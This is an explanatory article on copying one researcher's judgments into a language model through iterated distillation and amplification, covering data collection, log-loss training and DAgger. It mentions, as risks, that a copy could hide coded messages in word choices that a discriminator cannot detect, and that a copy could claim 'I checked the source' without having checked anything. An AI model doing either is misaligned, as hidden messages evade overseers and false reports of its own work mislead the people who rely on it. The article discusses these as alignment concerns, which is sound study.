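# Copying a researcher's answers into a machine-learning model by amplification and distillation

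## What it means to copy a researcher's answers

Copying a researcher's answers into a machine-learning model means training a computer program on many questions and the researcher's answers to them, until the program answers new questions as the researcher would. The idea comes from work on AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that do what people want. Its proponents hoped that a program that answers like a trustworthy person would be trustworthy too. Whether or not that is true, the technique is useful to anyone who has more questions than experts have time to answer.

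Hannah is a hypothetical researcher whose colleagues send her their plans for experiments. They ask her whether the result they expect would have an explanation other than theirs. She is good at this, but a careful reply takes her hours, so she can review only a limited number of plans.

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. A language model takes in text and produces text, and the numbers determine which text it produces. Training automatically adjusts the numbers to bring the outputs closer to a set of examples, called the training data. When each example pairs an input with the output the model should give, this is called supervised learning. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Mimetic models* describes how the chess program Maia is trained. Maia receives a position from a game between humans and predicts the move that the player made. After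 hundreds of millions of positions, it captures how people at different levels play. Unlike most chess programs, which look for the move that wins, Maia looks for the move a person would make, whether good or bad. A model copying Hannah would receive a planned experiment instead of a position and predict her reply instead of a move.

Imitation learning is training a model to do what a demonstrator does, with no separate measure of success. Few researchers use the term for their own work, but the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, argued that imitation is a dominant way of training. A program that recognises objects in photographs copies the people who labelled the photographs, and a translation program copies translators.

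### One question, several answers

"The answers Hannah would give" needs a precise definition before anyone can train a model on them. In a hypothetical plan, with invented numbers, a team has a language model that is poor at arithmetic. They will train it further on 10,000 worked solutions, each with every step written out, and compare its test scores before and after. If the score rises, they will conclude that the written steps taught the model to reason step by step. Could a higher score have another explanation?

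With five minutes and only the plan in front of her, Hannah will probably reply that it would, because the model has had 10,000 extra arithmetic problems and practice alone could raise the score, with or without the worked steps. She will probably add that the team should train a second model on the same problems with only the final answers. That is a decent reply, but with a week and a library (papers, data sets, a search engine) she might trace where the worked solutions came from and find many of the test problems among them, in which case the model may have memorised the answers. With a week but no library, her reply will fall somewhere in between, since she will have thought of the overlap but be unable to check it.

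Two months later, when she has forgotten her first reply, somebody gives her the same plan and the same five minutes again. She may go straight to the overlap because she read about a similar case that morning, or she may be tired and find nothing wrong.

| Hannah's conditions | Main answer: practice | Main answer: test problems in the training data | Main answer: no other explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
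| Five minutes, plan only | 60% | 15% | 25% |
| A week, plan only | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| A week, with a library | 8% | 90% | 2% |

*Invented probabilities of Hannah's main answer to the arithmetic plan.*

To capture all this, the model has to copy the researcher's question-to-answer function rather than a list with one answer per question. For each question, the function gives the probabilities of the answers the researcher would give under stated conditions of time, tools and information. In symbols, P(a | q, c) is the probability that the researcher gives answer a to question q under conditions c. For any one question and set of conditions, these probabilities add up to one. The top left number in the table is one value of Hannah's function. A perfect copy would have the same probabilities as Hannah, including her 25% chance of missing the problem when she has five minutes.

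Christiano described a function of this kind, called J, in an early essay, *Implementing our considered judgment*. J reads a file containing a question and writes a file containing the answer he would have produced after a few days with all his normal tools, including programming, experiments and conversation with friends. He held himself and his surroundings fixed, as though the same days were repeated with only the question changed, and he allowed J to be random.

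The conditions have to cover how questions are worded, as well as the time and library Hannah is given. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, an essay on the human side of such schemes, says that different ways of asking people about their values interact differently with their biases, so some yield better answers than others. It suggests that a question that sets a preference against a stated argument may get a more accurate answer than a bare "do you prefer A or B?". Hannah would probably reply differently to "Is this plan sound?" and "What is the most likely other explanation?", even on the same afternoon. It is also unclear what it means for a person to be in a program's situation. Christiano's solution, in the Arbital essay *Against mimicry*, is to picture the person working the system by remote control, so that whatever she sends out has exactly the format of the program's output. For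 Hannah, that means plans arrive as text and replies leave as text. She still has inputs that the program lacks, such as yesterday's conversation at lunch, and the program has to predict their effect on her answers too.

*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) uses a narrower function, h(q, u, t), for the judgement of person u on question q within time limit t. In its experiment, slower answers were more accurate, though by less than Evans and colleagues had hoped. The function has a single value for each person, question and time limit, so it can't represent someone giving a different answer when asked again.

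Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, used an index for thinking time. A₀(Hannah) is a system that forwards each question to Hannah and returns what she says after a day's thought. Aₜ(Hannah) is what she would say after 2ᵗ days, so each step up doubles her time. A₃(Hannah) has eight days, close to the week in the table, and A₋₈(Hannah) has about five and a half minutes. Shah used the index to compare people. He thought that, given a day each, he would do better than his correspondent on questions about the culture of Berkeley and worse on the culture of Wikipedia, partly because they had different information, but that with enough doublings he could make up the difference. He hoped that t = 13 might be an upper bound for himself, which is 8,192 days, or a little over 22 years. He put that at about his correspondent's age.

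Every copy of Hannah is a copy of her working within some time limit. A model trained on her five-minute replies is a copy of A₋₈(Hannah), however many replies it is trained on. More time does not always improve the answer. Christiano concedes in *Implementing our considered judgment* that a four-year-old's considered judgement about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction, and that no amount of reflection would tell someone the weight of Mars if they lacked the relevant facts. Shah's index therefore covers only some of the conditions under which Hannah answers, and the information available to her has to be specified separately.

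### Neither an emulated brain nor a general assistant

The question-to-answer function leaves out everything that happens in Hannah's head between the question and the reply. Evans and colleagues likewise sorted judgements by how long people took and whether they used outside information, and left the underlying thought process aside. A brain emulation would reproduce the working of her brain in a computer, and if the mechanism were right, it would give her answers on any subject. Nobody can do this for a human being. Copying only her answers is less demanding, because a model may reach the same answers by a quite different internal procedure. But a match on one range of questions does not guarantee a match on another.

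How closely a copy must match the researcher depends on its use. Engineers face the same issue with digital twins, which are computational models of a particular machine, patient or laboratory that operators keep updating from observations. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns against mistaking a twin for a perfect digital copy, and says a model good enough for monitoring may not be good enough for choosing an intervention. A copy of Hannah that can sort 200 plans into "look again" and "probably fine" might still be too coarse to choose which control experiment the arithmetic team should pay for.

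A general assistant, such as an ordinary chatbot, also differs from a copy because its developers train it on many people's writing and adjust it to suit many users. It may well give an excellent answer about the arithmetic plan, possibly a better one than Hannah's, but it isn't trained to give hers. If her colleagues only want good criticism, the assistant may be all they need. The copy is for colleagues who want to know what Hannah would say, because they have come to rely on her judgement and know roughly where it fails. Similarly, in chess, Maia plays like people of a given strength, while a model of one named player would let opponents prepare for games against that player. *MirrorMind* (2025) tries to simulate individual scientists from their publications, but these seldom show what a scientist would say about someone else's half-finished plan.

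### Where the proposal comes from

Christiano meant to build his function J by prediction. In his essay, he imagines a log of questions and his answers, and a program that predicts the next entry. To get an answer, one adds a new question to the log and reads the prediction. Christiano himself would answer one question in a hundred. He assumed a far stronger predictor than anyone had, and said that a more realistic one would force him to scale back the ambition. He thought plain copying, in which a program predicts what its user would do and then does it, was more sensible than it first looks, but in the essay for Arbital he called it ultimately seriously flawed.

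His fuller proposal, iterated distillation and amplification, alternates two operations. Distillation is training a fast model to reproduce the answers of a slower answerer, which may be a person, a person with help, or another model. Amplification is making an answerer more capable by giving it more time, tools or assistants before anyone copies its answers. The week and the library amplify Hannah, and a team of assistants would amplify her further. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, from Ought, a non-profit that ran experiments on these ideas, uses "distillation" in much this sense, for training fast systems to predict human judgements that grow more amplified as the process goes on. The rationale, as the alignment researcher Beth Barnes explained on the podcast AXRP (2021), is that one can model a good answer as what a person would say with more thought and resources. Taken to its limit, this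 idea becomes HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), an imagined unlimited tree of copies of one person who consult one another.

*Explanation of Paul's AI-Alignment agenda by Ajeya Cotra* (habryka, 2018), a post on the forum LessWrong, directs readers to a summary of the scheme by Cotra, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra presents the scheme as an answer to a trade-off. Training a system to narrowly emulate human judgement keeps it within the range of known human behaviour, which lowers the risk but also limits what the system can do. Training it towards a broad objective removes the limit, but nobody knows how to write down an objective that captures everything people care about. Amplification is supposed to raise the limit while keeping the training narrow.

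The name Hannah comes from Rafael Harth (2020), in *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*, who chose it for its first letter, H being the usual symbol for the human in the scheme. His Hannah answers questions in general and does not review experiments. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* leaves the method of distillation open, so long as it meets three requirements:

- The model imitates its source at some task and runs much faster.
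- It is only slightly less competent than its source at that task.
- The process preserves alignment: if Hannah is honest, her copy should be honest as well.

The scheme needs these conditions, but Harth does not claim that any existing method meets them, and he notes that the performance figures in his diagrams are made up. Speed is the easy condition. "Slightly less competent" is vague, because the acceptable loss of ability depends on how the copy will be used. In the full scheme, each amplification must add more ability than each distillation loses. For someone who wants only a single copy of Hannah, the limit depends on what the copy is for.

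Honesty is unusual because the same sentence can be honest when Hannah writes it and false when her copy does. After her week in the library, she writes "I checked the source, and many of the test problems are in it". A model trained on such replies may produce that sentence about a new plan without having checked anything. The copy would then be faithful to her style but break the third requirement. Harth prefers a model that only answers questions and takes no actions of its own, and he names supervised learning on question-and-answer pairs as one way to carry out the distillation for such a model.

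### Why anyone would want such a copy

The most obvious reason to make a copy is speed. Harth imagines a model that takes a few milliseconds to answer questions that take Hannah several hours. Many instances can also run at once, so a laboratory could ask the copy about every plan, including rough ones that nobody would bother Hannah with. Hannah could also give it the smaller questions that come up while she works on a large one.

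The other reason concerns the training signal, the information a training procedure uses to determine whether an output was good. In the board game Go, this signal is easy to get because anyone can see who won, even when the player is better than every human. As Harth's guide points out, most cases people care about are different. The quality of a long-term economic decision, for example, becomes clear only after years, and until then somebody has to judge it.

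Only some questions about an experiment can be marked by running it. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), a model receives the full description of a proposed experiment and gives a median estimate of the gain that a single run will measure. The estimate can be marked by running the experiment and comparing the two numbers. Hannah's question is about the same kind of experiment, but no run can mark her answer. The arithmetic team can measure a rise of nine points and still be wrong about the cause. A further experiment can test an alternative explanation, but somebody has to think of the explanation first, and the team went to Hannah for that. Her recorded answer is therefore used in place of a score, with the drawback that the training procedure treats her mistakes as correct.

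Such answers take a long time to produce. Ought estimates that a slow judgement, one that needs deliberation and research, could take five hours. At that rate, a thousand examples from Hannah would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work.

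## Collecting questions and answers from the researcher

If Hannah spends fifteen minutes on each question instead of five hours, 2,000 questions take her 500 hours, or 12.5 forty-hour weeks. That is a lot of an expert's time, but a laboratory could plan for it. Whoever builds the training set must choose the questions, decide how much time and which tools she may use, record her answers and her confidence in them, and keep some of the question-answer pairs out of training.

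### Choosing the questions

The question distribution is the range of questions the training examples come from and how often each kind appears. Training reduces a model's errors on its examples, so the model gets best at the kinds it sees most. Suppose 1,800 of Hannah's 2,000 plans concern language models and 40 concern experiments on human volunteers. She often worries that test problems have leaked into the training data when she reviews the language-model plans, and that volunteers have guessed the purpose of the study when she reviews the others. A model that replies "check for leaked test problems" to nearly every plan would agree with her on many of the 1,800, and its mistakes on the 40 would hardly affect its total error.

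Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) warn in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* that the distribution of questions determines how a model allocates its capacity, so the designer has to choose it carefully. In their scheme, the distribution must also cover the smaller questions that come up on the way to an answer. If colleagues will ask Hannah's copy "Could these worked solutions come from the same website as the test?", the training set should include questions of that size as well as whole plans.

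More variety does not always help. *Transforming the Voice of the Customer* (2025) describes fine-tuning a language model (further training a model that has already learned from a large body of text) on the work of professional analysts who identify customers' needs. With 600 examples, the model did equally well whether they came from ten product categories or only four. Presumably the analysts do much the same thing whatever the product. But Hannah does something different for volunteers than for language models, so her training set needs examples of both.

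The most obvious source of questions is Hannah's real work, the plans her colleagues send her. The copy will have to handle plans like these, including their omissions and bad explanations. But many of them are similar, and thirty plans from one team may differ only in the numbers. Colleagues who know her usual objections also address them before writing to her, so the objection she considers most important may be rare in her files. Her old replies are harder to use than the plans. Nobody recorded how long each one took her, and a model can't learn anything from "same problem as last time" unless it also has the previous plan.

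Questions written for the purpose can fill the gaps. Someone could write two versions of the arithmetic plan, one in which the test comes from the same website as the worked solutions and one in which the team writes the test afterwards. If Hannah's answer changes, the two examples show which detail she responded to. A language model can produce such questions in bulk. For *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote questions in batches, using a different seed for each batch to vary them. The same model also wrote the responses, but here the responses have to be Hannah's. Invented plans also tend to contain made-up flaws, which are easier to spot than a fact that a real team forgot to mention.

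Published papers and posts are the cheapest source. In *Active Domain Knowledge Acquisition with 100-Dollar Budget*, Wu, Moraffah and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o extract five question-and-answer pairs from each of a large set of biomedical papers. They discarded pairs whose questions their base model could already answer and kept 48,219. Two biomedical researchers gave a random sample of 100 pairs an average quality score of 3.85 out of 5. This method is reasonable for collecting what papers assert, but much worse for copying their writers' judgement.

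Hannah might report in a paper that her team removed all test problems from the training data, but she would probably not mention the five other explanations she considered that week, or why she dropped four of them within an hour. Those rejected ideas are a large part of what her colleagues want from her. Published answers are also polished, may be the work of several co-authors, and seldom amount to "I can't tell from this plan". Even when a judgement is on record, the conditions under which it was made may be missing. Evans and colleagues point out, for example, that reviewers of academic papers do not reveal whether they spent ten minutes or two hours. A model can learn Hannah's subject and vocabulary from papers, but most of the examples of her judgement should come from plans she has reviewed.

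### Recording an answer

For each plan, Hannah sees the text, a fixed question ("What is the most likely other explanation, if there is one?") and a clock. The instructions state whether she may search the web, open the data set or phone a friend. The record should include both the time limit and the time she used. In the 2018 experiment by Evans and colleagues, people could stop early, so some of the judgements labelled slow took thirty seconds or less. If Hannah has an hour but stops after four minutes, a model trained with the one-hour label would learn to treat her four-minute answer as the result of an hour's work.

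Hannah should answer in free text, because a choice between "sound" and "unsound" would discard most of what she knows. She can also write down her reasoning, which is useful as training data too. Evans and colleagues had trouble with answers that contained too little information. Their participants chose one of twenty probabilities that a statement was true, and many of the answers were 95 to 100% for easy questions or 50 to 55% for hard ones. Evans and colleagues recommended richer answers, such as text or a choice among many categories, but warned that these are harder to predict. They also recommended practice questions and less ambiguous wording. Hannah could practice on twenty plans and discard those answers.

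She shows her uncertainty by giving each explanation she names a probability, such as 70% for practice and 20% for leaked test problems. These probabilities are most useful if she is calibrated. Ought told its volunteers that when a calibrated person judges things 90% likely, for example, they happen roughly 90% of the time. Its app gave the volunteers feedback on their calibration, which it could do because its arithmetic and fact-checking questions had known answers. Hannah can get similar feedback only on plans where a later experiment settled the question.

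Her stated 70% is how strongly she believes an explanation, whereas her question-to-answer function gives the chance that she would name that explanation if asked. She might name practice as the explanation every time and be only 70% sure of it each time. Asking a question once doesn't show how much her answers vary, so she has to answer some questions twice.

### Keeping some questions back

Some pairs must be kept out of training for testing, because a model can do well on questions it has seen by memorising the answers. Hannah might set aside 300 of the 2,000. All the questions about one plan, and preferably all the plans from one project, should be on the same side of the split. If she chose the 300 at random, the copy could learn her opinion of a plan from a training question and repeat it on a test question about the same plan.

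Evans and colleagues had a version of this problem because they drew their test set at random. A person's fast judgement about a question could be in the training data while the same person's slow judgement was in the test set. They therefore removed the matching medium-length judgements from the training data, and removed each matching fast one with 80% probability.

A split by date is stricter. Wu and colleagues took their questions from papers published in 2024 and used a model whose training data ended in early 2023, so the data could not have contained the answers. Hannah could set aside her most recent plans for testing, provided that neither the plans nor her replies are public.

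The test needs extra questions of rare kinds. If volunteer plans make up 2% of the total, a random sample of 300 will include about six, too few to show how well the copy handles them. For their puzzles, Christiano and colleagues drew a third of the test questions from the largest size, a third from the smallest and the rest from the sizes in between, a mix they chose to give a useful picture of progress. Hannah's colleagues could likewise test the copy on thirty volunteer plans and report that score separately.

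### Fewer questions for longer

With the same 500 hours, Hannah could answer many more questions or think much harder about a few.

| Time per question | Questions in 500 hours | What Hannah has time for |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 6,000 | Read the plan and write down her first objection |
| 15 minutes | 2,000 | Weigh two or three explanations against each other |
| 1 hour | 500 | Look up a paper or sample the data |
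| 5 hours | 100 | Trace where the data came from |
| 40 hours | 12, with 20 hours left over | Investigate each plan as she would her own |

*The question counts are arithmetic; the last column is a guess about a hypothetical researcher.*

Six thousand quick answers would cover nearly every kind of plan Hannah's laboratory produces. But in the invented table of her probabilities, she names leaked test problems 15% of the time after five minutes and 90% of the time after a week with a library. A model trained on her quick answers would learn to make the same omissions. Twelve week-long answers would each be close to her best work, but they wouldn't show how she handles the hundreds of kinds of plan they leave out.

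These figures also assume that reviewing plans is all she does. At ten hours a week, 500 hours take nearly a year, and her opinions may change before she finishes.

A compromise is to mix the two. Hannah could answer 3,000 questions at five minutes each and 50 at five hours each, so each kind would take 250 hours. The quick answers would show the range of her judgement, and the slow ones would show how it changes when she investigates. Ought proposed this mixture, with the quick judgements as noisy labels and the slow ones as the target. Whether it works depends on how well the quick answers predict the slow ones.

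### The slow-judgement study of 2018

Evans and colleagues, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Ought, studied this question in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*. They asked people to judge the same item after different lengths of thought. In one task, people made Fermi comparisons, estimating whether one quantity is smaller than another, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. In the other, they used a search engine to help judge whether statements by American politicians were true or false.

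In the Fermi task, participants had 15 seconds to give a first probability, 60 more seconds to change it and another 180 to change it again. In the political task, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The main study relied on volunteers because, in a pilot with paid online workers, it was hard to reward honest effort without also rewarding people who looked up the answers. The Fermi data contained 18,577 judgements by 619 people on 2,379 questions, and the political data contained 7,974 judgements by 594 people on 1,769 statements. Half the participants in each task answered five questions or fewer.

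Evans and colleagues then hid most of the slow judgements from their algorithms and measured how well the algorithms predicted the slow judgements in the test set. On Fermi questions, the best method had a mean squared error of 0.098 when it could train on all the slow judgements outside the test set, and 0.114 when it had them for only about 3% of person-question pairs. Always predicting 50% gave an error of 0.138. On political statements, the corresponding errors were 0.123, 0.127 and 0.137.

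The quick judgements made up for much of what was missing, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because they differed so little from the slow judgements that they were bound to be decent substitutes. Hannah's five-minute and week-long answers may be much further apart. The best method also ignored who was answering and what the question said. It worked from everybody's judgements on the same item, so it would be useless for a new plan that nobody has judged yet. Evans and colleagues acknowledged these limitations and called their dataset problematic.

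One of their baselines always predicted that a person would give the correct answer with complete confidence. Its error was 0.216 on Fermi questions and 0.242 on political statements, far worse than always predicting 50%. Knowing the correct answers isn't enough to predict people's answers well, because people are often unsure and sometimes wrong.

Evans and colleagues suggested that future work collect more data per person and use tasks that reward longer thought. They also suggested using either a far larger set of questions or a task on which pretrained language models would be useful. They had tried to fine-tune language models, but the models overfitted, learning the peculiarities of a small dataset instead of general patterns.

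### How many answers are enough

Pretrained models have since become much better, and fine-tuning one no longer takes millions of examples. In LIMA, a well-known demonstration, 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses were enough to fine-tune a model with 65 billion parameters. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) uses it to argue for a few good examples over many poor ones. *Behavioral Couplings* also uses 1,000 pairs for each behaviour it trains into a model. At fifteen minutes each, 1,000 answers would take Hannah 250 hours.

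*Transforming the Voice of the Customer*, the study of customer needs, is closer to Hannah's case because its examples came from professionals. Performance rose steadily from 75 examples to 600 and then levelled off, although 1,549 were available. Six hundred answers would take Hannah 150 hours, a little under four weeks. But the study scored outputs on whether they described a customer need, gave enough detail and followed from the source. A model can pass all three tests and still choose a different need from the one a particular analyst would choose. A copy of Hannah has to pick the explanation she would pick, and that may take many more examples than learning what a competent review looks like.

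The number also depends on what the model knows before it sees Hannah's answers. Christiano and colleagues trained models on puzzles such as finding the shortest path through a network. The models needed tens of millions of examples when trained directly on correct answers, but only 6,000 to 24,000 queries to the expert, a simple program, to learn how to break the puzzles into smaller questions. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need far more queries. If a pretrained model already knows what a control experiment is, it needs Hannah's answers only to learn what is particular to her.

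Hannah's colleagues can estimate as they go how many answers they need. They could train the model on the first 75 answers, then on 150, 300 and 600, and test each version on the questions they kept back. If the score is still rising at 600, more answers from Hannah will probably help. If it has levelled off, more answers of the same kind probably won't, though the model's answers may still differ a lot from hers.

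### Choosing the next question

So far, someone has chosen the questions in advance. In active learning, a program looks at the answers it already has and chooses the question whose answer should teach it most. Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, measure this by expected information gain:

EIG(x) = H(Z | answers so far) − E[ H(Z | answers so far, plus the reply to x) ]

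x is the candidate question, Z stands for the answers to be predicted, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. E is an average over the replies the person might give, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Z is whether Hannah will raise the issue of leaked test problems on some later plan, and the model puts this at 50%, or one bit of uncertainty. Candidate A is the arithmetic plan, with worked solutions from an unnamed website. The model gives a 50% chance that she will raise the leak there. If she does, its estimate for the later plan rises to 90%; if she doesn't, it falls to 10%. Either way 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so question A gives 0.53 bits of information about Z. Candidate B is a plan so vague that her reply will be a matter of chance. The model is just as uncertain about her reply, but neither reply would change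 its estimate for the later plan, so question B gives no information about Z. A simpler rule, "ask whatever the model is least sure about", would rank the two questions equally.

Wang and colleagues trained a model on the past answers of many respondents. For each new respondent, the program chose questions from a pool of twenty in order to predict the answers to five others. Its predictions were better than those made from randomly chosen questions on an opinion survey, a set of mathematics exercises and a game of twenty questions. The advantage was largest for answers that fewer than 30% of respondents gave. The relative gain on these answers was more than ten times the relative gain on all questions in the exercises and the game, and five times in the survey. This matters for Hannah because her colleagues come to her for objections that most people would not raise.

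The method needs a model that already predicts people well. When Wang and colleagues used a base model without their training to choose questions in the game, accuracy on the rare answers was almost 15% lower than when questions were chosen at random. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) finds that language models are unreliable both at updating their beliefs after an answer and at choosing the next query. Training them on the choices of a program that computes the probabilities explicitly closed most of the gap between the models and the program. The first obstacle to using the method for Hannah is that she is only one person, whereas Wang and colleagues relied on the histories of many respondents. Her laboratory would have to ask her colleagues to review some of the same plans.

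Wu and colleagues tested active choice with five real experts, one doctor and four doctoral students, and a simulated budget of $100. A language model judged that the trained model's answers captured the meaning of the reference answers 15.2% of the time with their method, 12.5% with the best rival method and 7.5% with random choice. Part of the advantage came from sending each question to the right expert, which doesn't help when there is only one expert. But their method also favors questions that differ from those already chosen, so it would not send Hannah thirty near-identical arithmetic plans.

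Other recent results are less encouraging. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models on which of two answers a judge preferred, and found little or no benefit from selecting the pairs by the model's uncertainty. Selection also made each cycle about twenty times slower, though this matters less for Hannah, since fifteen minutes of her time are worth much more than a few minutes of computing. Their judges were models, and they tried only one selection method, on models of up to seven billion adjustable numbers. But *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) also reports that none of four selection strategies reliably beat random choice for labelling hate speech on TikTok.

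An easy way to improve on purely random choice is to sort the questions into kinds and draw at random within each. *Robust Active Learning for Few-Shot Example Selection in Text-to-SQL* (2026) compared this method with its own selection algorithm for turning ordinary questions into database queries. At large budgets, the paper's algorithm beat this method in only one evaluation, and the evidence there was weak.

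Hannah's colleagues could therefore draw 1,400 training questions at random within each kind of plan, and let a program choose another 300 once the first copy predicts her answers reasonably well. If the program chooses badly, they lose 75 hours of her time. They should fix the 300 test questions before they start collecting training questions. A program that looks for informative questions will tend to pick plans the copy is unsure about, and a test made of those would underestimate how well the copy does on ordinary work.

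## Training the model to predict the answers

Hannah's colleagues now have 1,700 recorded answers to train the model on. They use the same procedure that developers use to train language models on ordinary text. They give the model a plan, compute the probability it assigns to the reply Hannah wrote, and adjust the model's parameters to raise that probability.

### The log loss

The standard objective is to maximise the log-probability of the recorded answers. Programmers usually flip the sign and minimise the result, called the loss. If the model gave Hannah's answer probability q, the loss on that question is −ln q nats. The loss is 0 if the model gave her answer a probability of 100%, 0.69 if it gave 50% and 4.61 if it gave 1%.

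A written reply has a probability too, because a language model produces text one word-piece at a time (a short word, or a fragment of a long one) and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. If the first three pieces of Hannah's reply get 50%, 80% and 90%, together they have a probability of 0.36 and a loss of 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 1.02 nats. Over the whole training set, the procedure minimises

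−Σᵢ Σₜ ln π(aₜ | x, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

Here x is the i-th plan, aₜ is the t-th piece of Hannah's reply to it, and π is the model's probability for that piece, given the plan and the pieces before it. Researchers who train robots on human demonstrations call the same procedure behaviour cloning.

Suppose Hannah answers only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a result could have another explanation, and she says "yes" 80% of the time on plans of a certain kind. If the model predicts "yes" with probability q on those plans, its expected loss is −0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q).

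| Model's probability of "yes" | Loss if Hannah says "yes" | Loss if she says "no" | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.54 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.93 |

*Losses in nats for an invented Hannah who says "yes" 80% of the time.*

The slope of the expected loss is zero where 0.8/q = 0.2/(1 − q), which is at q = 0.8. The same holds for any number of possible answers. If Hannah gives answer a with probability p(a) and the model predicts q(a), the expected loss is

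−Σ p(a) ln q(a) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a) + Σ p(a) ln [p(a)/q(a)]

The first term on the right depends only on Hannah. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. The model therefore does best when its probabilities equal hers.

The training therefore rewards the model for copying her inconsistency too. Suppose the right answer is always "yes", but she says "no" 20% of the time because she is tired. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 99% is closer to the truth, but its loss is 0.93, compared with 0.50 for a model that gives it 80%, so training pushes the model back towards saying "no" a fifth of the time. Her colleagues can avoid this by always taking the copy's most probable answer instead of drawing one at random. That removes her occasional slips, but not the mistakes she makes most of the time. If her usual five-minute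 answer to plans like the arithmetic one is "practice", the copy will give that answer every time, even when the test problems did leak.

The loss also depends on wording. "Practice alone could explain this" and "the extra problems would do it" express the same judgement, but the model has to predict every piece of whichever one Hannah wrote. In a reply of 500 pieces, perhaps ten express the verdict. A model can therefore lower its loss a good deal by learning her favourite phrases, so her colleagues should check its verdicts separately on the questions they kept out of training.

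### Training against a discriminator

The alternative is to train two models against each other. The copy writes replies, and the discriminator estimates whether Hannah or the copy wrote a given reply. The copy's score rises when the discriminator is wrong. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* compares this with the log-probability method, which it calls retrodiction.

A discriminator can show when a copy is doing badly in absolute terms. Arbital's example is a person who always solves Sudoku puzzles. A discriminator can check the copy's solutions against the rules and detect its failures. The log loss alone doesn't show whether a copy is doing badly. A loss of 0.50 nats is the best possible if Hannah says "yes" at random 80% of the time, but it is poor if she is completely consistent and the model has missed the detail that decides her answer. This is another reason to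 ask her some questions twice.

The discriminator only penalises differences it can detect. In Arbital's example, a person always produces photographs of cat drawings, and the copy produces photographs of cat drawings with messages hidden in them. If the discriminator can't find the messages, it doesn't penalise the copy for them. A copy of Hannah could hide a message in a long review by choosing between "perhaps" and "maybe" according to a code. Nothing in the training would make a model do this, but the worry is that nothing would stop a model that had come to have some reason to pass information along.

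Arbital lists no such problem for log-probability training. The model's score depends on the probability it gave to the words Hannah used. She used no code, so any probability the model gives to coded replies leaves less for hers.

Log-probability training has a different theoretical gap, which is that some behaviour is easy to imitate but hard to assign probabilities to. For example, a computer can easily pick two large primes and multiply them, but nobody knows a fast way to tell such products from other large numbers with no small factors, so a model can't easily give these products a high probability. This hardly matters for reviews of experiments. A language model already computes a probability for each piece of text it writes, and most developers use the log loss.

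### Starting from a pretrained model

Seventeen hundred replies of 300 words each would total 510,000 words, about the length of five novels. That is far too little to teach a model English or experimental design, but a pretrained model has already trained on trillions of words, including many reviews of experiments. It can usually list practice and leaked test problems before it sees any of Hannah's replies, so her replies only have to change how likely it is to name each one. In an invented example, the model might name leaked problems 5% of the time on plans like the arithmetic one before this training, and 15% of the time afterward, matching Hannah's rate.

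The drawback is that the copy's replies are only partly based on Hannah's answers. If she has often reviewed a kind of plan, her answers will outweigh what the model learned before. If she has reviewed that kind only twice, the reply will sound like her but come mostly from what other people tend to write. The choice of training questions therefore also determines which kinds of plan the copy reviews using her judgment.

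Instead of fine-tuning the model, Hannah's colleagues can put some of her old plans and replies in the prompt, the text the model reads before a new plan. This takes minutes and needs no training run. If Hannah changes her mind about an old plan, someone edits the example and the copy changes the same day. But if a plan takes 1,000 word-pieces and a reply 500, all 1,700 pairs come to 2.55 million, which the model would have to process again for every new question. In practice, someone would have to pick a few dozen pairs or summarize how Hannah thinks, and whatever they leave out has no effect on the copy.

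### Errors in long answers

Suppose the copy picks a word-piece Hannah would not have picked 0.1% of the time, and that these errors are independent. A reply of 500 pieces then has a 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 61%, chance of containing no errors, so 39% of such replies contain at least one. Many of these errors would be harmless, such as an odd adjective.

But errors in text aren't independent, since each piece depends on the ones before it. Suppose the copy writes in its second sentence that the test problems come from a different website, when Hannah would have asked where they come from. The copy must now continue a reply that she would never have begun, and none of its training examples show how she would go on.

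Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound on this effect that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Let ε be the chance that the copy errs at a step when it is in a situation the expert would have got into, and let each step cost at most 1. Over T steps,

cost(copy) ≤ cost(expert) + T²ε

One factor of T is there because an error can happen at any of the T steps, and the other because the copy, once in an unfamiliar situation, may get everything wrong until the end. With T = 500 and ε = 0.001, the extra loss could be as high as 250, whereas errors that did not spread would add 0.5 on average. The worst case is not just an artefact of the proof, since in a sequence-prediction example that Ross and colleagues cite, the formula gives about 92 wrong outputs out of 500 at the same error rate.

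Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Applied to Hannah, it would go like this:

1. Train the copy on replies that Hannah wrote herself.
2. Let the copy write replies to new plans, and stop each one at some point.
3. Ask Hannah what she would write next, given everything on the page so far.
4. Add her continuations to the old examples, retrain on all of them, and repeat.

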